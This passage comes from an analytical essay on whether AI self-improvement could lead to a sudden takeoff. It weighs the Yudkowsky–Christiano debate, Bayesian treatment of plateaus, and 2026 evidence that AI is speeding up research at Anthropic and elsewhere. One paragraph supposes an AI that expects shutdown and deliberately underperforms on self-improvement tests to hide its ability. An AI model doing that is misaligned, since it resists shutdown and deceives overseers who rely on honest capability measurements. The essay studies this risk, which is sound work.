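| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |

After 100 rounds, the two systems are only about 10% apart. Fermi's pile went through more than a thousand rounds every two minutes, but an AI system that took a month per round would need more than eight years to complete 100. A system at 0.999 would also be easy to notice, since its total gain would eventually be a thousand times its first improvement. If k rose in small steps, there would therefore be plenty of warning unless the rounds were very short.

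Yudkowsky's other reply, about time, is better. Christiano's argument implies that mediocre systems will come before excellent ones but doesn't show how long before. Yudkowsky suggested a month, or possibly an hour. If k rises by 0.1 with each generation of AI and a generation takes six months, going from 0.5 to 1 takes two and a half years. If a generation takes a week, the same rise takes five weeks, and hardly anyone would have time to plot the trend.

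His evidence is again human evolution. Animals had been evolving larger brains for hundreds of millions of years, but the step from chimpanzee-like apes to humans took only about seven million. Alexander calculates that the same fraction of AI's history, counted from 1955, would be about one year. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it may have left large, easy improvements in those abilities unmade, whereas AI companies are constantly looking for such improvements.

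Christiano has the stronger argument here, and later events support it. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a mediocre self-improver in 2025, with a k measurably above zero, and more than a year later its successors still don't clearly accelerate. If Yudkowsky replied that these systems are poor rather than mediocre, he would need a definition of "mediocre" that someone can apply before the excellent system arrives.

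Alexander also doubts the comparison with a chain reaction. He imagines a person whose brain is a computer he can edit, and who can study AI for as long as he likes. The first breakthrough takes this person a year and makes him slightly cleverer. The second may take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is cleverer. Nothing corresponds to a neutron escaping from the pile, so he never loses what he has gained. If his breakthroughs take one year, then two, four, eight and so on, he never stops improving, but anyone who watched for the decade after the eight-year one would call it a plateau. Alexander thinks it is better to ask how long each step takes than whether k changes from 0.99 to 1.001.

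He also thinks Yudkowsky needs more evidence for a sudden jump. Someone who has driven a thousand miles across a gently sloping plain and met three cliffs would need a good reason to believe that the biggest cliff lies just out of sight.

A threshold might be hard to see from below because the abilities that matter may jump even if the measured score rises smoothly. A commenter called Gwern gives an example from language models, using a score where lower numbers mean better prediction of text. A model that scores 0.95 is a toy and one that scores 0.90 is still largely useless, but one that scores 0.80 is useful. Nobody could have worked this out from the score alone. Similarly, k might stay low as test results improve, then rise sharply once a system can carry out a whole research project. Researchers would have to measure k itself to see that rise coming, because a general test of ability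 wouldn't show it.

World economic output would be an even worse guide to whether a threshold is near. Yudkowsky notes that regulators can delay useful products for years without delaying research inside a laboratory. He also considers an AI that hides its ability because it expects people to shut it down. Such a system could deliberately do badly in tests of self-improvement, and its plateau would then reflect only the ability it chose to show.

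### How far should a plateau change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The observation multiplies the odds of one view over the other by how many times more probable the observation is on the first view than on the second. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose a weak self-improving system has a 0.99 chance of levelling off if a sudden takeoff is impossible, and a 0.95 chance if it is possible. Each plateau then shifts the odds against a sudden takeoff being possible by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who began by giving that possibility a 50% chance should move to 49%. Twenty independent plateaus shift the odds by (0.99/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.3, which lowers the 50% to about 30%, a real but modest change for so many failures.

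EURISKO's plateau counts only slightly against Yudkowsky's view but heavily against the bolder claim that recursion alone is enough for a takeoff. If that claim were true, even a weak recursive program should usually take off, so its chance of levelling off might be only 0.2. One plateau then shifts the odds against the claim by a factor of 0.99/0.2, or about 5, which lowers a 50% probability to 17%. A second independent plateau lowers it to below 4%.

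A plateau is also stronger evidence against a sudden takeoff when the system is more capable. In each row of the next table, the chance of levelling off is still 0.99 if a sudden takeoff is impossible, and the observer starts out giving a 50% chance that one is possible.

| System that levels off | Chance of this if a sudden takeoff is possible | Shift in the odds | Probability of a possible takeoff afterwards |
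|---|---|---|---|
| Blind editor, like EURISKO | 0.95 | 1.04 | 49% |
| Competent programmer | 0.8 | 1.2 | 45% |
| Nearly as good as human AI researchers | 0.5 | 2 | 34% |
| Better than the best human AI researchers | 0.1 | 9.9 | 9% |

One plateau in the last row is stronger evidence than fifty in the first. But the whole dispute is over which numbers belong in the second column. Someone who thinks the threshold lies far above human ability could write 0.95 in every row, and then no plateau would provide much evidence. Yudkowsky can't do this consistently, because he put the threshold well below a very fast AI with von Neumann's ability. Anyone else who uses the argument should fill in the column before the next system stops improving.

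Plateaus that share a cause count as fewer independent observations. If twenty systems fall into four groups of five, and all the systems in a group stop for the same reason, they provide only four independent observations, which shift the odds by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 2.3. AM and EURISKO would form one such group. Recent systems overlap too, because many use the same type of model and several stop when their verifiers miss errors.

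*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) proposes as a general law that verification, rather than capability, determines where self-improvement can work. In a comparison of seventeen fields, how well a system could check its results still mattered after controlling for capability, but capability no longer clearly mattered after controlling for checking. Seventeen fields are too few to establish a law. If the law holds, though, most plateaus share a cause, and k depends more on how well people can build verifiers than on how capable the system is, so a graph of k against capability would use the wrong variable.

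### Scaling laws for self-improvement

The example so far uses only whether a system levelled off and ignores the most useful information, which is how high it got before it did. If k is approaching 1, successive systems should reach higher plateaus in a regular way, and researchers can test that while all the systems are still below the threshold.

*From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026, calls for research of this kind. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict how well a larger model will do. Genewein and colleagues want "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would use the early part of a run to predict when it will plateau and at what level. They propose to identify each way AI can improve AI, measure its present effect, and fit a separate law to it. One law might cover better code and designs, another better training data, and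 a third the gains from groups of specialised agents. They also want to know how far a fixed model can get by searching for longer, and how much that depends on the quality of the verifier.

Predicting the end of a single run from its beginning has the same problem as fitting an S-curve too early. Comparing finished runs avoids part of this problem. Researchers could build the same self-improving agent on five generations of language model, let each run until its gains stop, and plot the first gain divided by the total for each generation, as in the table above. They would still have to extrapolate to the next generation, but from plateaus they had already observed.

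Hardly any existing results are suitable, because most runs either ended before a clear plateau or relied on material from people. Suitable runs would need to use the same tasks, verifier and amount of outside help, and researchers would need to report that help separately. *MetaRSI / RSI2* similarly says that every result should have two numbers, one for what the system amplified and one for what it imported.

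Companies would have to supply some of the evidence, since the most capable systems run inside them. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used to train recent models and the share of research spending that goes on running AI. The best experiment on their list would give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental computing, to show how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in the experiment or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computers.

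Scaling laws for ordinary training have predicted results well over a limited range, but Genewein and colleagues note that simple ones sometimes break down. A scaling law for self-improvement would be least reliable in the case Yudkowsky fears. If k jumped from 0.6 to 1.5 from one generation to the next, all the data would come from before the jump, and the law would predict another plateau.

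## Is AI's part in AI research speeding progress up?

AI companies already run a much larger self-improvement loop than any single program's, in which researchers use current models to write code, run experiments and build the next models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. This loop includes people who can invent new methods, which EURISKO and AlphaGo Zero couldn't do for themselves.

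If k is rising towards 1, this loop should be speeding up. The best evidence of a speed-up is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the research non-profit METR published in November after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most earlier evidence showed AI doing more of the work without any clear change in the pace of progress.

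### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

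Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company admits there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it is completed. A task can move from AL3 to AL4 without getting done any sooner, and agents may lead many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before.

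Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also reports large gains on a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In under a year, Claude went from making the code run about 3 times faster to about 52 times faster. This result is self-reported too, and it comes from a task where success is easy to check. The code that companies use to train their main models has much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years tuning it. AlphaEvolve, for example, made one piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster.

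Evidence from everyday research work is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These figures don't support Naam's reading, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), of an earlier OpenAI chart as showing flat success rates in 2026. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

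When an agent succeeds half the time, someone still has to check which attempts succeeded. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Lambert predicted this effect from Amdahl's law.

### Where agents failed at open-ended research

Most of those tasks have a clear measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on questions that don't. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it learned from.

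For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. It couldn't look up the answer, because the papers weren't public. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would, giving scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computer set-ups, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. They were weakest at judging which ideas to pursue. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper arguing that no such detector could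 work.

AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One grader wrote that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". AM's run deteriorated similarly after it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture. When the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, it made most of the same mistakes, although it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

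Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The researchers also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The scores were so low that bias probably doesn't explain them. But the experiment doesn't show how much this weakness slows a company down. People can choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents, and much of the progress in AI may come from improving things that are easy to measure.

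### A test that ran out of long tasks

METR's time horizon is meant to show how quickly agents are becoming able to do longer projects. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of sixteen-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours, even if it finishes the four-hour tasks in ten minutes.

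METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's updated 2026 estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. On that account, companies sped up progress by putting more resources into this newer kind of training. The acceleration also began in 2024, when AI was doing much less of the research, so it is weak evidence of a feedback loop.

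The measure has since reached its limit. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the longest METR could measure without new tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly every task, its results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100. Longer tasks are expensive to add because a skilled person must spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

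### Has the pace doubled?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is less likely to hit a ceiling, because it combines many tests of different difficulty. The best score on it has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, with no clear speedup in 2026.

But steady growth on this index isn't slow growth. Each point represents a roughly constant percentage increase in effective computing power (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use,

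**points gained = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective computing power)**

so 15 points a year means that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year.

Anthropic initially found no doubling either. The company has promised stronger safety measures once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models hadn't reached that point. In September, it reported no sustained doubling due to AI in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is a report published with a new model). However, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a figure of "at least 1.5x" from the same card in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

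METR's estimate is higher. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express quotes this result in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for well-specified tasks were 1.3 or 3.

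Epoch's steady line and METR's steeper one can both be right. METR saw scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, while Epoch's public index can't include models that outsiders haven't tested. Epoch's line also follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind the leader can double its own pace for a while without changing the line much.

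METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. AI's help therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. This means Anthropic's September finding and METR's November finding are closer than they look.

They differ partly over what counts as crossing Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, takes it to require that overall progress doubles and that AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

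The figure of 80% is much less certain than the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He defends the redactions by saying the details would help others go faster.

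Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic before, finding in May that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect. According to The Indian Express, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

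Even if they are right, progress needn't be 12 times as fast. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI speeds up only the research work and doesn't directly supply more chips or data. Doubling overall progress should therefore take much more than doubling research.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect give a rough idea of how much more. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds about 10 points a year to the index. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which adds about 7. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to add 24 points a year to raise the yearly total from 17 to 34, which means improving about 3.4 times as fast as before.

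People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the researchers work at a different company, but 1.7 is far below 12.

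### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In their September paper, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback is about 60% as strong as it would need to be for gains to compound. That estimate depends heavily on engineers' reports of their own productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch index, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

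Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. The next table repeats their calculation with other gains, including the range of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers. The value of k is the gain per point divided by their threshold of 15%.

| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.3 |
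| 4 times | 9% | 0.6 |
| 9.4 times | 15% | 1 |

These are averages over more than a year, and the feedback seems to be getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

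The newest productivity reports would put k higher still. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points. If Anthropic's best internal model is less than five points above Mythos 5, the reported doubling of productivity between the two models would put k above 1. But this calculation treats people's impressions as measurements. It also ignores a warning from Cunningham and colleagues that research needs more than labour, so total research effort rises less than researchers' productivity.

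A shortage of computers could weaken the loop again by limiting experiments and by keeping companies from benefiting from some better algorithms that work only in larger training runs. Local opposition is already making computers harder to add. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026.

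### What steady progress can hide

Suppose two companies both gain 15 points every year while their research problems get 30% harder. The first gets no help from AI and keeps up by increasing its staff and computers by 30% a year. The second never adds staff or computers, but AI makes its research 30% more productive each year. Their progress graphs are identical, but Burtsev's reproduction number is 0 at the first company and 1 at the second, where AI's help exactly offsets the rising difficulty.

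Epoch's steady line is therefore consistent with either a weak loop or a fairly strong one. Sceptics can point out that companies have also been adding staff and chips very quickly. If human effort, computing power and AI's help all increased and progress only stayed steady, research must be getting much harder. Someone who expects a takeoff can answer that progress would have slowed without AI. To tell which is right, we would need to know what happens to progress when a company stops using the agents, or when it stops adding people and chips.

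METR's result is harder for sceptics to explain, because progress at Anthropic sped up. But a faster pace doesn't mean that k has passed 1. Feedback eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k), so a lasting doubling due entirely to AI needs a k of only 0.5, as in the earlier example of engineers who add one point a year. METR's 80% implies a 1.7-fold speedup, which needs a k of about 0.4, and even a threefold speedup needs only 0.67. Sceptics can therefore accept METR's figures and still expect no takeoff.

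These values could be too low, because recent improvements may not have had time to feed back into AI research. If k is still rising, the pace will rise too. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra says much the same of superintelligence if the acceleration compounds, but whether it will is disputed.

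Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder. That is weak evidence, because S-curves flatten only late. The acceleration METR found is in benchmark scores, which mostly reflect well-specified tasks. Agents could keep speeding up that kind of progress while remaining poor at the judgement the NeurIPS questions required. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

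The next year of data should distinguish these possibilities better than the last one did. Suppose Anthropic is now gaining 30 points a year, twice its old pace. If AI gave research a one-time boost that has stopped growing, the pace will gradually fall back towards 15 as the problems get harder. If k has settled at about 0.5, the pace will stay near 30. If the pace doubles after every 30 points, the next 30 will take a year, the following 30 six months, and the 30 after that three months. METR could check by repeating its assessment at the end of 2027, provided the tests still contain enough tasks the models fail.
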